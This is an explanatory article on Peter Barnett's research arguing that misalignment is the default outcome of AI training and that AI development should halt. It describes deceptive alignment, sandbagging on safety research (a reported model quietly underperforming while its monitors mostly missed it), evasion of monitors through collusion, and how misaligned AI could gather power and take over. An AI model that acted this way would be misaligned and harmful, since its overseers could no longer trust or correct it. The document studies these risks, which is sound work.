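# Peter Barnett on misalignment as the default outcome and the case for an international halt to AI development

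## Barnett's path from physics to AI governance, 2022–2024

Peter Barnett is a researcher on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. He and Jeremy Gillen argued in January 2024 that powerful AI built with current methods will by default pursue goals its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. He and colleagues at MIRI have since argued that governments should prepare for an international agreement to stop the most dangerous AI development.

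Both claims start from how companies build AI. A modern system is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, not a programmer, adjusts them a little at a time to improve a score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the network predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Developers then use human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. All this takes computing power, or compute, which researchers often count in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

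Training of this kind is behavioral, meaning that it shapes a network's outputs without specifying what happens inside. This creates the problem of alignment, which is to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. This can happen because the score used in training is a poor measure of what people want, which is a failure of outer alignment, or because the network learns something else even though the score is fine, which is a failure of inner alignment. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exit is always in the same corner may learn to find exits or to go to that corner, and both earn the same score in training. MIRI worries most about such failures in a superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, because people could not count on correcting it afterwards.

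Barnett came to AI safety from physics. MIRI's staff page lists a master's degree from the University of Otago, in New Zealand, and published research in quantum optics and quantum fluids. In 2022 he joined the first cohort of MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers. According to MATS, he worked there with Leo Gao. He also worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In December 2022 he moved to MIRI, initially to do technical alignment research. Kwa (2023), in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, describes a small team there that began with Vivek Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa, loosely mentored by Nate Soares. Gillen, Barnett's later co-author, joined the team in 2023.

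### Learning from teachers who make mistakes

At the Berkeley center, Barnett worked on reward learning, in which an algorithm infers from people's choices how much they value each outcome. That value, a number called the reward, then serves as the training score. Developers usually collect choices from many people, but the standard algorithms treat them all as coming from one person. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) examined what an algorithm gains by distinguishing between these people, whom they call teachers. They found that the most reliable teacher is not always the best one to ask.

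Their model of a teacher is a common one in the field. Someone who compares options A and B picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options and β is the teacher's consistency. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random. The higher β is, the more dependably the teacher picks the better option.

A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if A is better by 1 unit of reward, and 95% of the time if A is better by 3 units. With enough answers, the learner can use the formula to work out the size of the gap from the rate. A teacher with β = 10 picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices at a gap of 1, and practically never at a gap of 3, so both rates look like 100%. The learner finds out very quickly that A is better but almost nothing about how much better, because that information comes from the teacher's mistakes.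 Too many mistakes also make the gap hard to estimate. At β = 0.1 the two rates are about 52% and 57%, and the learner would need a great many answers to tell them apart.

In the algorithm, each option's reward is a weighted sum of its measurable features, and the learner holds a probability distribution over the possible weights. For each random pair of options, the learner calculates how wrong the distribution would be, on average, after each teacher's answer. It sends the pair to the teacher with the lowest expected error, then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Barnett and his co-authors proved that with unlimited random queries to teachers whose β is positive and finite, the distribution converges to the true weights.

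They then simulated a restaurant recommender that considered cleanliness, spiciness and whether the place is vegan-friendly. The learner could choose from 21 simulated teachers, with β spread evenly between 0 and 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Picking the teacher by expected error beat always asking the most consistent one, picking at random, and always using β = 1. Consistent teachers helped most early on, when the learner still had to find out which option was better. Later, the learner did better with more error-prone teachers, because their mistakes revealed how much better that option was.

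The result is neat but rests on strong assumptions, most of which Barnett and colleagues list themselves. The teachers all share the same true preferences, they err at random and never through a common bias, and the learner knows each one's β in advance. The last assumption matters because β and the reward gap appear in the formula only as a product. A rate of 95% fits a gap of 3 with β = 1 exactly as well as a gap of 1 with β = 3, so a learner with the wrong β will get the size of the gap wrong. It is also unclear how useful the size is. Perfectly consistent answers to enough varied questions would still show how the features weigh against one another and would hide only the overall scale, which does not affect which restaurant ranks first. Barnett's co-authors extended the idea without him in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), which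 added differences in teachers' expertise and in the cost of asking them.

### Early arguments about deception and oversight

The mistakes in that model are harmless, and the learner allows for them. In 2022 Barnett had already written about systems that exploit a judge's mistakes, in posts on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk.

*Framings of Deceptive Alignment*, from April 2022, tries to distinguish two things that people were calling deception. Barnett named one of them Goodhart deception, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In this kind, training reinforces whatever looks good to the judge. His example is an early experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand ended up between the ball and the camera, where it only seemed to be holding the ball. This requires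 no goal or plan, because training strengthens any trick that earns reward. Barnett expected the problem to grow as tasks became more difficult, since harder tasks are usually harder to judge.

Consequentialist deception, as Barnett called it, does involve a goal. ("Consequentialist" here describes a system that chooses actions for their effect on the future, not the ethical theory.) Suppose that partway through training a network has come to pursue an objective of its own. If it acted on that objective openly, its score would drop and gradient descent would alter the weights that produce the objective, or people would switch the system off. The network therefore serves its objective best by behaving well until training ends. Barnett considered this the more dangerous case because the hidden objective could be arbitrarily far from the intended one, particularly if it formed early. He also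 thought that for this kind of deception a system would need a concept of deception, some model of itself as able to deceive, and a motive, all at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already had the concept in the sense that it could write a story about one person deceiving another.

He argued that an inspector's ability to catch such a system depends on how the deception arises. Training might build it into the weights, for instance as a component that detects training and switches behavior accordingly. Good enough tools could then find it without running the model. But the weights might contain only general reasoning ability, and the system might work out anew each time that deception is useful. Inspectors then could not find the deception without running the model.

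Readers pushed back a little. One doubted that real systems would divide so cleanly between those two possibilities, and another saw no benefit in grouping fooling a judge with hiding a goal when the two were so different. Barnett agreed that they were close to unrelated. He replied that he had written the post because he kept hearing people treat evidence that AI systems fool judges as evidence that they might be hiding goals. By that standard, the robot hand shows that training can produce a convincing trick, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems hide goals.

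In September 2022, Barnett turned to a proposed remedy. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* discusses schemes in which something with access to a model's internals checks it for misalignment, even while its behavior looks fine. These checks should begin as early as possible, because a model that is already deceptive might obscure its own workings. But at the very start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish, so a search for coherent features or bad behavior finds nothing. The new model also cannot help with the checking, although many proposals rely on a strengthened version of the model to oversee itself because large models are too complicated for people to inspect alone. Barnett concluded that some pretraining has to come before any oversight, so developers need assurance that this pretraining does not itself introduce misalignment.

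One reader thought this was much easier than Barnett did. The reader argued that capabilities grow smoothly and fairly predictably with scale, so developers can use the previous model, or a smaller one, to check the new one from the start. That answers who does the checking, but developers then have to trust the older model, and the reader granted that such a chain of trust is hard to ground. It also doesn't make the random starting weights any easier to inspect. That may hardly matter if a network that can't yet produce a sentence can't scheme either. It would then matter how early in pretraining the danger could begin, and the post gives no estimate.

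### MIRI's turn to policy

By the time Barnett arrived, MIRI had lost confidence in its own research program. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described how this happened in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It tried several approaches, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the latest, a research push begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI then began cutting back its alignment research, and in 2023 it began moving into governance and public communication (MIRI, 2024).

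Bourgon's update made that move official in January 2024. MIRI's top aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Where the political will for a halt is missing, Bourgon proposes an "off switch" as the next best option, meaning the legal and technical means for governments to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decide to. MIRI would continue alignment research at a lower priority.

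Bourgon gave two reasons. First, MIRI had become less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across the board. Second, MIRI had become more hopeful about politics. A magazine article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been received better than MIRI expected, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement that ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, Bourgon had also heard the majority leader ask those present for their probability of doom.

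The political part of this is weak evidence, since attention from senators and magazine readers falls far short of an enforceable treaty. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than any other plan he knew of. One MIRI staff member disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the update, arguing that research remained the institute's real advantage and that it should do technical work in support of regulation, such as safety standards. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the update also appeared, predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

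Barnett's documented part in the turn begins with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, whose work looks much like the work requested in the footnote. Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, founded the team in February 2024, and MIRI lists Barnett as a founding researcher. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) lists Thiergart and Barnett as the only members that spring, with plans to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year. The team was to study the weaknesses of existing proposals, including responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safeguards they will adopt as their models grow more capable. It was also to design alternative standards and advise policymakers. MIRI (2024) reported that by June the team had sent comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and had commented on a framework for AI risk from four US senators.

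Posting as peterbarnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett also urged people in AI safety to shift their focus to halting the growth of AI capabilities as soon as possible. He blamed their reluctance largely on deference to high-status figures who would not take a position that seemed extreme. He thought a full plan for what comes after a halt could wait until the world was out of immediate danger.

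## The 2024 argument that misalignment is the default

Barnett's call for a halt rests on a prediction he and Gillen made in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (2024). They argued that an AI capable of large scientific projects will pursue goals nobody intended if developers train it in the usual way. They expected the result to be human extinction or a total loss of control over the future. They spoke for themselves, not for MIRI. They were fairly confident of most of their individual claims but thought parts of the report probably contained mistakes, perhaps serious enough to change the conclusion.

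Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett's argument concerns AI that can carry out what they call hard tasks on its own. It does not require superintelligence, and they did not consider the AI systems of 2024 dangerous. A hard task allows a vast number of courses of action, very few of which succeed. People can define it only by its outcome, and the obstacles are new and varied. Their examples include curing cancer, the Manhattan Project and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. They expected alignment research to be a hard task too, so the argument would apply to companies that planned to have AI do that research. They accepted that an AI could safely write simple code, which is not a hard task.

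### Why hard tasks require goals

Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer. People can only describe the result, for instance a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. Barnett and Gillen call a goal of this kind consequentialist, and they define it with a formula:

MI(actions; goal | future state) ≤ ε

MI stands for mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about one thing from another. The vertical bar means "given that the observer already knows", and ε is a number close to zero. The formula means that once an observer knows how things turned out, learning what the AI did along the way adds almost nothing about whether it met its goal. For example, if the cancer is gone and the patient is well, the treatment worked, whichever experiments led to it.

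Early actions and states show whether a constraint was met, and the later outcome adds almost no information. Someone who has watched a laboratory's work knows whether it kept a promise not to experiment on animals, without needing to know whether the patient recovered. Many tasks combine constraints with a desired outcome. In chess, the constraint is to make only legal moves and the desired outcome is checkmate.

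The formula only defines such a goal. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI will have one because of the obstacles it must overcome. Training cannot supply a ready-made response to each obstacle, because there are far too many and some are of kinds nobody has seen. An AI needs less computation and can handle more cases if it stores a description of the desired outcome and works out a response when an obstacle appears. An AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to an outcome will probably overcome another of roughly the same kind, so the best way to predict its behavior is to ask what it is trying to bring about. Its behavior need only fit that goal closely enough for it to manage hard tasks.

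This is hard to dispute as a description of behavior, since an AI that reliably reaches an outcome despite surprises is more or less by definition steering toward it. But such an AI need not treat its overseers as another obstacle. A person can be very resourceful about curing cancer and still refuse to fake data. Barnett and Gillen allow for constraints of this sort, though they doubt that simple ones will hold against an AI that is searching for ways to succeed. A ban on false statements, for example, still permits misleading true ones. So a lot depends on whether training can instill the right goals and constraints.

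### An assistant that works four hours at a time

Hard tasks also require an AI to learn things that its training did not include. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, invented Monte Carlo methods to evaluate complicated integrals numerically. People could decide what the AI should learn next, but they would have to understand the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. The work would then go little faster than human research. If they simply follow the AI's suggestions, the AI is in effect directing its own learning.

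Barnett and Gillen consider a compromise that may look safe, in which an AI research assistant does the equivalent of four hours of human work very quickly, then reports back to a researcher. The aim is to speed up research 30-fold, so that a field gets through a year's work in under two weeks. A researcher with a 12-hour day must then oversee 360 hours of work a day, or 90 four-hour tasks. That leaves 8 minutes to read each result and assign the next task.

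If developers wipe the assistant's memory after every task, it spends the next one catching up. A scientist new to the Manhattan Project could not have caught up and done useful work in four hours either. If developers let the assistant keep its memory, it can build up skills and plans over many tasks, so it is no longer a four-hour assistant. The researcher also has 8 minutes to understand four hours of work in a new field.

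The researcher has so little time for supervision largely because the example assumes a 30-fold speed-up. At that speed the AI does about 97% of the work, which is roughly what Barnett and Gillen mean by an AI doing science. With a threefold speed-up, the same researcher would have 80 minutes per task and could reject any result that didn't make sense. The AI would be safer but less valuable. So the example shows that greater speed leaves less time for supervision, but not that every useful speed is dangerous.

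### How training leaves goals open

The report centers on a list of ways training can produce the right behavior for the wrong reasons. Feedback on behavior cannot separate right reasons from wrong ones, much as the choices in Barnett's reward-learning model could not separate a teacher's consistency from the size of the reward gap.

An AI can behave well in training because of a false belief rather than a value its developers wanted it to have. Suppose developers train an AI to solve puzzles and penalize it whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. They hope it will come to treat hacking as off limits, but it might instead come to believe that hacking doesn't work. Its behavior in training would be the same either way, but an AI that only holds the false belief may start hacking once it discovers that hacking works.

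An AI can also learn a constraint that is separate from its goal. Developers might train an AI to make money legally and punish it when they catch it stealing from bank accounts. The AI could learn the goal of making money, along with a separate reflex that blocks anything resembling theft. Later it might get around the reflex by hiring someone else to break the law. Barnett and Gillen compare this to a fear of heights, which people try to overcome when it gets in their way. One reader of the report found the idea speculative. One author replied by pointing to addictions that people wish they didn't have and to the urge to breathe in while holding one's breath. Those examples show that minds can contain such reflexes, but not how often training would give an AI a reflex instead of a real constraint.

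An AI's goals may change over time. It might take its goal for each puzzle from the written instructions, which works as long as the puzzles are short. On a much longer project, it could run into text that only resembles instructions and switch goals. Barnett and Gillen grant that an AI whose goals shift like this would most likely break down and be neither capable nor dangerous, but they worry about one that stays competent after the switch.

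An AI can start to value something as an end after pursuing it as a means. For example, an AI that runs a factory gets better results if it has influence over the employees, so training rewards it for pursuing influence as well as for managing well. The AI may come to value power over people a little for its own sake. This makes no difference in training, but it could matter a great deal if the AI later gets a chance at far more power than the factory offers.

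An AI might also behave well to protect a hidden objective until training ends, as Barnett had described in 2022. The rewards themselves may be wrong too. If human judges have predictable biases, training favors answers that exploit them. Flawed rewards are a failure of outer alignment, but the other problems could arise even with perfect rewards.

Any one of these failures would be enough to misalign an AI, and Barnett and Gillen conclude that training is extremely unlikely to produce the intended goal. The list alone doesn't establish that. They don't estimate how often each failure would happen, and even if many goals fit the training, it doesn't follow that training picks among them at random. Networks routinely handle new examples well, although countless rules would fit the training examples equally well and fail on new ones. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes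 this kind of reasoning when people use it to predict that AI will scheme. Barnett and Gillen themselves note that training should produce the right goal more often if the method happens to favor it, so their conclusion depends heavily on whether training favors what people intend.

Gillen still stood by the argument in a later review. He described this part as a broader version of a counting argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with less emphasis on deliberate scheming and more on the messy, biology-like internals of a trained network. He thought the point people most often missed was that an advanced AI keeps learning and growing in ways that training leaves open. He would now split the report up and cut at least half the words. He would also start from an AI's need for true beliefs about the world, because readers easily read too much into talk of goals. He wrote that the report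 did not seem to have made its conclusions much more widespread.

### From the wrong goal to catastrophe

Barnett and Gillen argue that wrong goals are dangerous when they leave out something people care about, so that the best outcome by the AI's standards is terrible by human standards. Their example is an AI tasked with curing cancer that comes to value knowledge because so much of its training rewarded discovery. If it were free to act, it might build massive instruments to study particular stars. It would have reason to take resources for the project and to disempower people, because they might stop it. An AI with modest goals would have less reason to do this, but Barnett and Gillen doubt that developers can keep every part of an AI's goals modest and still have it take on a project like curing cancer.

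Barnett and Gillen thought it would be extremely difficult to get useful work out of a misaligned AI by monitoring and restricting it. Overseers would often struggle to judge its research, so the AI could stall the work or steer it in useless directions. A weaker AI acting as a monitor would understand even less, and an equally strong one might collude. Asking for explanations would not help much, since explaining and misleading take nearly the same skills. They conceded that close monitoring hinders escape much more than it hinders honest work, and that control would become far easier if people could read an AI's reasoning from its internals. They thought aligned AI was possible, but unlikely with current methods. They asked developers to stop trying to build powerful AI through behavioral training, though they did not expect any to do so.

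### Objections from readers

Readers on LessWrong disputed several of these steps. A commenter called Simon objected that science could be as self-contained as chess. A chess program picks strong moves without resisting being turned off, because nothing outside the game affects its choices. Simon argued that developers could likewise reward scientific ideas for their quality and not for their effects, and expected training to produce an AI that ignores those effects because that is the simpler way to solve the problem. On this view, an AI that builds a fusion rocket would be dangerous, but one that designs a rocket from general principles probably would not.

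Barnett replied that science usually involves experiments in the real world. He added that people judge research partly by what it will do for them, so even a reward for good ideas pushes the AI to think about people and their aims. Simon then conceded that a fully automated scientist would be dangerous, but still defended an assistant that only thinks up theories. Gillen accepted that developers can define what counts as a solution in chess and formal theorem-proving without mentioning the future. But he said they don't know how to do this for a rocket, because an AI can only reject a design with weak metal by considering what would happen to the metal.

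That seems right, but predicting what would happen to a rocket is different from caring whether anyone builds it. Gillen raised the possibility of an AI that plans for a hypothetical world and has no goals for the real one, and Simon said that this was more or less the idea. Gillen agreed that a safe science AI could exist in principle, but he and Simon still disagreed about what ordinary training would produce, which is hard to settle by argument.

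Another commenter, Thomas, thought the division into outcomes and fixed constraints left out an important possibility, that an AI's goal could refer to a concept the AI refines as it learns, partly from human feedback. Such a goal might hold up as the AI became more capable. One of the authors replied that this AI would still have the dangerous property, because it could get past many kinds of obstacles to whatever its goal turned out to be. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, since people would want an AI to persistently pursue the right concept. A more direct reply in the same thread was that behavioral training offers no way to ensure that an AI ends up with this kind of goal, which returns the dispute to how training selects among goals.

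One reader also disputed the step to catastrophe, arguing that it assumes a sudden leap from helplessness to near-total power. If AI systems gained power gradually, the reader said, they would do better for a long time by trading and obeying the law than by risking a fight. They could legally become far richer than people, and would want stable property rights. An author replied that the argument doesn't require a sudden leap. Misaligned systems could obey the law while they had to, gather power and trust, and stop obeying it once that was safe. They could also collude and divide everything among themselves.

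The reader doubted that AI systems would unite against humanity, and expected people to live off capital and pensions once their labor was worth little. That would require laws that keep protecting people after they have lost nearly all their bargaining power. Another participant, who thought the report's argument was basically right, put the chance that such a scenario ends in violent conflict at about 70%, not 95%.

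### Testing the argument on the evidence of 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. A LessWrong commenter then pointed out that Barnett and Gillen had listed Fermat's Last Theorem among their hard tasks. AI had now proved something comparable, and as far as anyone could tell it had behaved well.

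Whether this is a counterexample depends partly on how much Claude did alone. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Barnett and Gillen define powerful AI as a program that can perform hard tasks autonomously, and a proof that a mathematician guided for much of the way does not clearly show that ability. Claude may still meet their looser standard of dramatically speeding up human work.

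Their main worry about oversight also didn't apply to the proof. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People could therefore be sure of the result without following it all or trusting Claude, whereas nobody can check a cancer treatment that way. Gillen had already exempted formal theorem-proving in his exchange with Simon, though this fits poorly with the report's own list.

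The proof still counts somewhat against the report. Barnett and Gillen predicted that AI capable of hard tasks would be too dangerous to use, and an AI did much of the work on a task like one of their examples without visible harm. A defender could say that a scheming AI would behave well too, but then no amount of good behavior could count against the argument. Mathematics probably should not have been on the list. The commenter added that a Nobel-worthy AI discovery in biology within the next few months would not be surprising. That would be a harder test, especially if an AI planned the experiments itself.

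*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models that bear more directly on whether alignment training carries over to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

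The direct approach failed, as Barnett and Gillen would expect. The success of the others is a problem for their argument, because it suggests that developers have more influence over how behavior generalizes than the report allows. But the test measured only behavior, so an AI that behaved well only because it believed misbehavior wouldn't benefit it could also pass. The test also used fictional dilemmas, which are very different from months of self-directed research.

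OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when researchers presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as work on making AI more capable. The model did not reveal that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens behavior that earns reward.

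This comes close to the quiet sabotage of alignment research that Barnett and Gillen predicted, but the apparent motive does not match as well. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, though it did not find the exact cause. It thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors. The behavior looks more like an ethical objection expressed in the wrong way than a hidden plan for power. Training still produced something the developers did not intend, in the kind of work where Barnett and Gillen most feared it.

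Researchers at Anthropic were not confident in alignment training either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that it "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This supports the claim that behavioral training is imprecise, though it is a team's general judgment and not an experiment. It gives less support to the rest of the argument, which requires an AI that competently pursues some other goal across many situations, because behavior that varies with context could also come from a system with no stable goal.

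## The limits of safety tests and four possible government responses, 2024–2025

If training leaves a model's goals uncertain, developers can still test the model before release. By 2024, evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, made up a large part of the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most tested for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to design a biological weapon. Late that year, Barnett and his colleague Lisa Thiergart published two papers on how much one can conclude from a reassuring result.

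### What a test can and cannot show

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. Researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, on buffer overflows, a type of bug that can let an attacker take over a program by overfilling part of its memory. The model exploited 5% of them. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

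A test sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot fix this as long as testers only observe behavior, because nobody has a principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do. By itself, the GPT-4 Turbo case shows only that the first testers fell far short and that better ones got further. A thorough enough test might come close to the limit of a model's abilities, but the testers wouldn't know how close.

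How much this matters depends on who might use the ability. If the worry is misuse, testers only have to find whatever an attacker could find. They can do this in principle if they have an advantage over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose this advantage if someone publishes or steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart thought AI companies were far from able to stop a determined state from stealing them.

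A misaligned AI acting on its own is harder to test for, since it might use abilities that no human tester has found. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes overcome this by training the model further on examples of the dangerous task, but they have no examples of an attack that only the AI has thought of. Researchers also set up honeypots, situations in which an AI could apparently do harm unobserved. An AI that tries to do harm in one is misaligned, but an AI that behaves well may have recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research, which makes sandbagging less hypothetical, although OpenAI detected it.

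Companies also use tests to decide whether they can safely train a stronger model. They look for a precursor, a weaker ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and continue if they don't find it. Barnett and Thiergart called the assumptions behind this unjustifiable. Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly relied on a "safety buffer" between the precursor and the danger, and OpenAI's framework did so implicitly. But a model could cross the buffer between one test and the next, or both abilities could appear together because they have a common cause. Developers might still catch the dangerous ability before release, which could be soon enough to prevent misuse but too late if the model is misaligned, since training it and using it inside the company might be enough to lose control of it.

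### Ten assumptions to defend

A month earlier, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had proposed regulation based on these problems in *Declare and Justify*. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it did badly on dangerous tasks would have to publish the assumptions behind that argument and defend them to outside experts. Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions about existing models and seven about future ones, but do not claim the list is complete.

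The buffer overflow test can serve as an example. Suppose a developer had used the 5% score to argue that GPT-4 Turbo could not help criminals break into company networks. The developer would have to defend three assumptions:

- **Threat modeling:** the developer has considered every way the model could help. Buffer overflows are only one, since criminals also get in with stolen passwords and deceptive emails.
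- **Proxy validity:** a model that cannot exploit the test programs cannot help with a real break-in either. This is false if there is another way in, and a model that is poor at overflows may write excellent deceptive emails.
- **Elicitation:** the testers got the model's best performance. The later score of 100% shows that they didn't.

The safety argument therefore fails, whether or not GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. The developer could report that the model scored 5% on this test with these tools, but could not infer anything more from that score.

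To argue that the next model will be safe too, the developer would also have to show that:

1. it has considered every threat the next model could pose, including new kinds;
2. its tests are a good measure of the precursor abilities;
3. a model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursors;
4. testers can bring out the precursors fully;
5. the gap in compute between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall within it;
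6. it is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as compute;
7. its forecasts from all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart thought developers might be able to track the inputs, especially if the law required them to report honestly. Forecasters could earn trust with a good track record, but they had none yet and might not have many generations of models left in which to build one. Nobody could rigorously show that precursors are necessary or that the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability is large enough. A model will probably write basic programs before it writes complicated ones with hidden back doors, but few dangerous abilities have such an obvious precursor.

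Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its safety tests, just as they would if a test had revealed a danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart also think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so a strict regulator would have to stop any high-risk project whose case for safety depended on such tests, however good the results.

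*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard. AI providers would also have to support their claims, but the evidence they need would depend on how severe an error could be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. Extinction is irreversible and as severe as an error can be, so the two standards might require much the same evidence for that risk.

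Barnett and Thiergart admitted in the December paper that they had no adequate replacement for tests to propose. In the meantime, they recommended much better security and giving outside auditors the same access to models that developers have. They also wanted companies to set red lines well below the point of real danger, and to stop at those lines until they had a principled argument for safety.

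### From a different method to a full stop

In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen knew of no route to lasting safety without an aligned powerful AI, and they asked for a different way of building one. Barnett's forum note instead gave priority to a halt. The note probably dates from December 2024 or slightly earlier, because it sits just below a comment linking to an Anthropic announcement from that month. He wrote that there was no plan to improve the situation if capabilities kept growing at the current rate. He also predicted that people would come to wish they had changed course earlier, even judging by what they knew at the time.

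Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has since agreed with Barnett about the missing plan. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also believed Anthropic was trying its best, so people can accept that there is no plan and still disagree about whether to keep building.

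Barnett and his co-authors gave several reasons to doubt that finding and fixing each model's problems before building the next will be enough. In December 2024, he and Thiergart warned that when a test reveals a danger, commercial and political pressure will favor a quick, incomplete fix, or an argument that the test is too unreliable to act on. They added that if AI takes over AI research, models may improve too fast for human testers to keep up.

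In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher added that developers need to move slowly to notice and solve problems, so those in a race will solve only the easiest ones. They thought AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They expected AI to go from roughly human-level to superhuman in less than a decade, and potentially much less, while alignment might need decades of research. They saw "a high likelihood of catastrophe, including human extinction" on the default path.

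This depends on alignment research being slow compared with everything else. Fixing problems as they appear could work if AI speeds up alignment research just as much, or if weak models show the same problems that strong ones will have. Barnett and Scher would not rely on AI's help with alignment, but they suggest preparing safety projects in advance for AI systems to carry out, in case a government pushes ahead anyway.

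### Four scenarios

Barnett and Aaron Scher, his colleague on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, wrote an agenda that presents the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole. It organizes about 400 research questions around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher rated each response on the risk of loss of control to AI, misuse by people such as terrorists, war between great powers, and lock-in of a harmful order such as a lasting global dictatorship.

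| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Light-Touch is closest to the world of 2025. Governments may help companies with security, but executives and boards decide what to build. Barnett and Scher expected the companies to race one another, foreign states to steal their models, and openly released models to reach terrorists. They doubted this arrangement could last, because governments would intervene once private companies could upset the balance of power. Having more developers might make power less concentrated, but one of them could still seize power.

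Some people hope to limit the harm from the spread of dangerous AI through defensive acceleration, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's idea of investing heavily in technology that protects people. Barnett and Scher replied that biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against, and that the threat of retaliation won't deter a suicidal terrorist.

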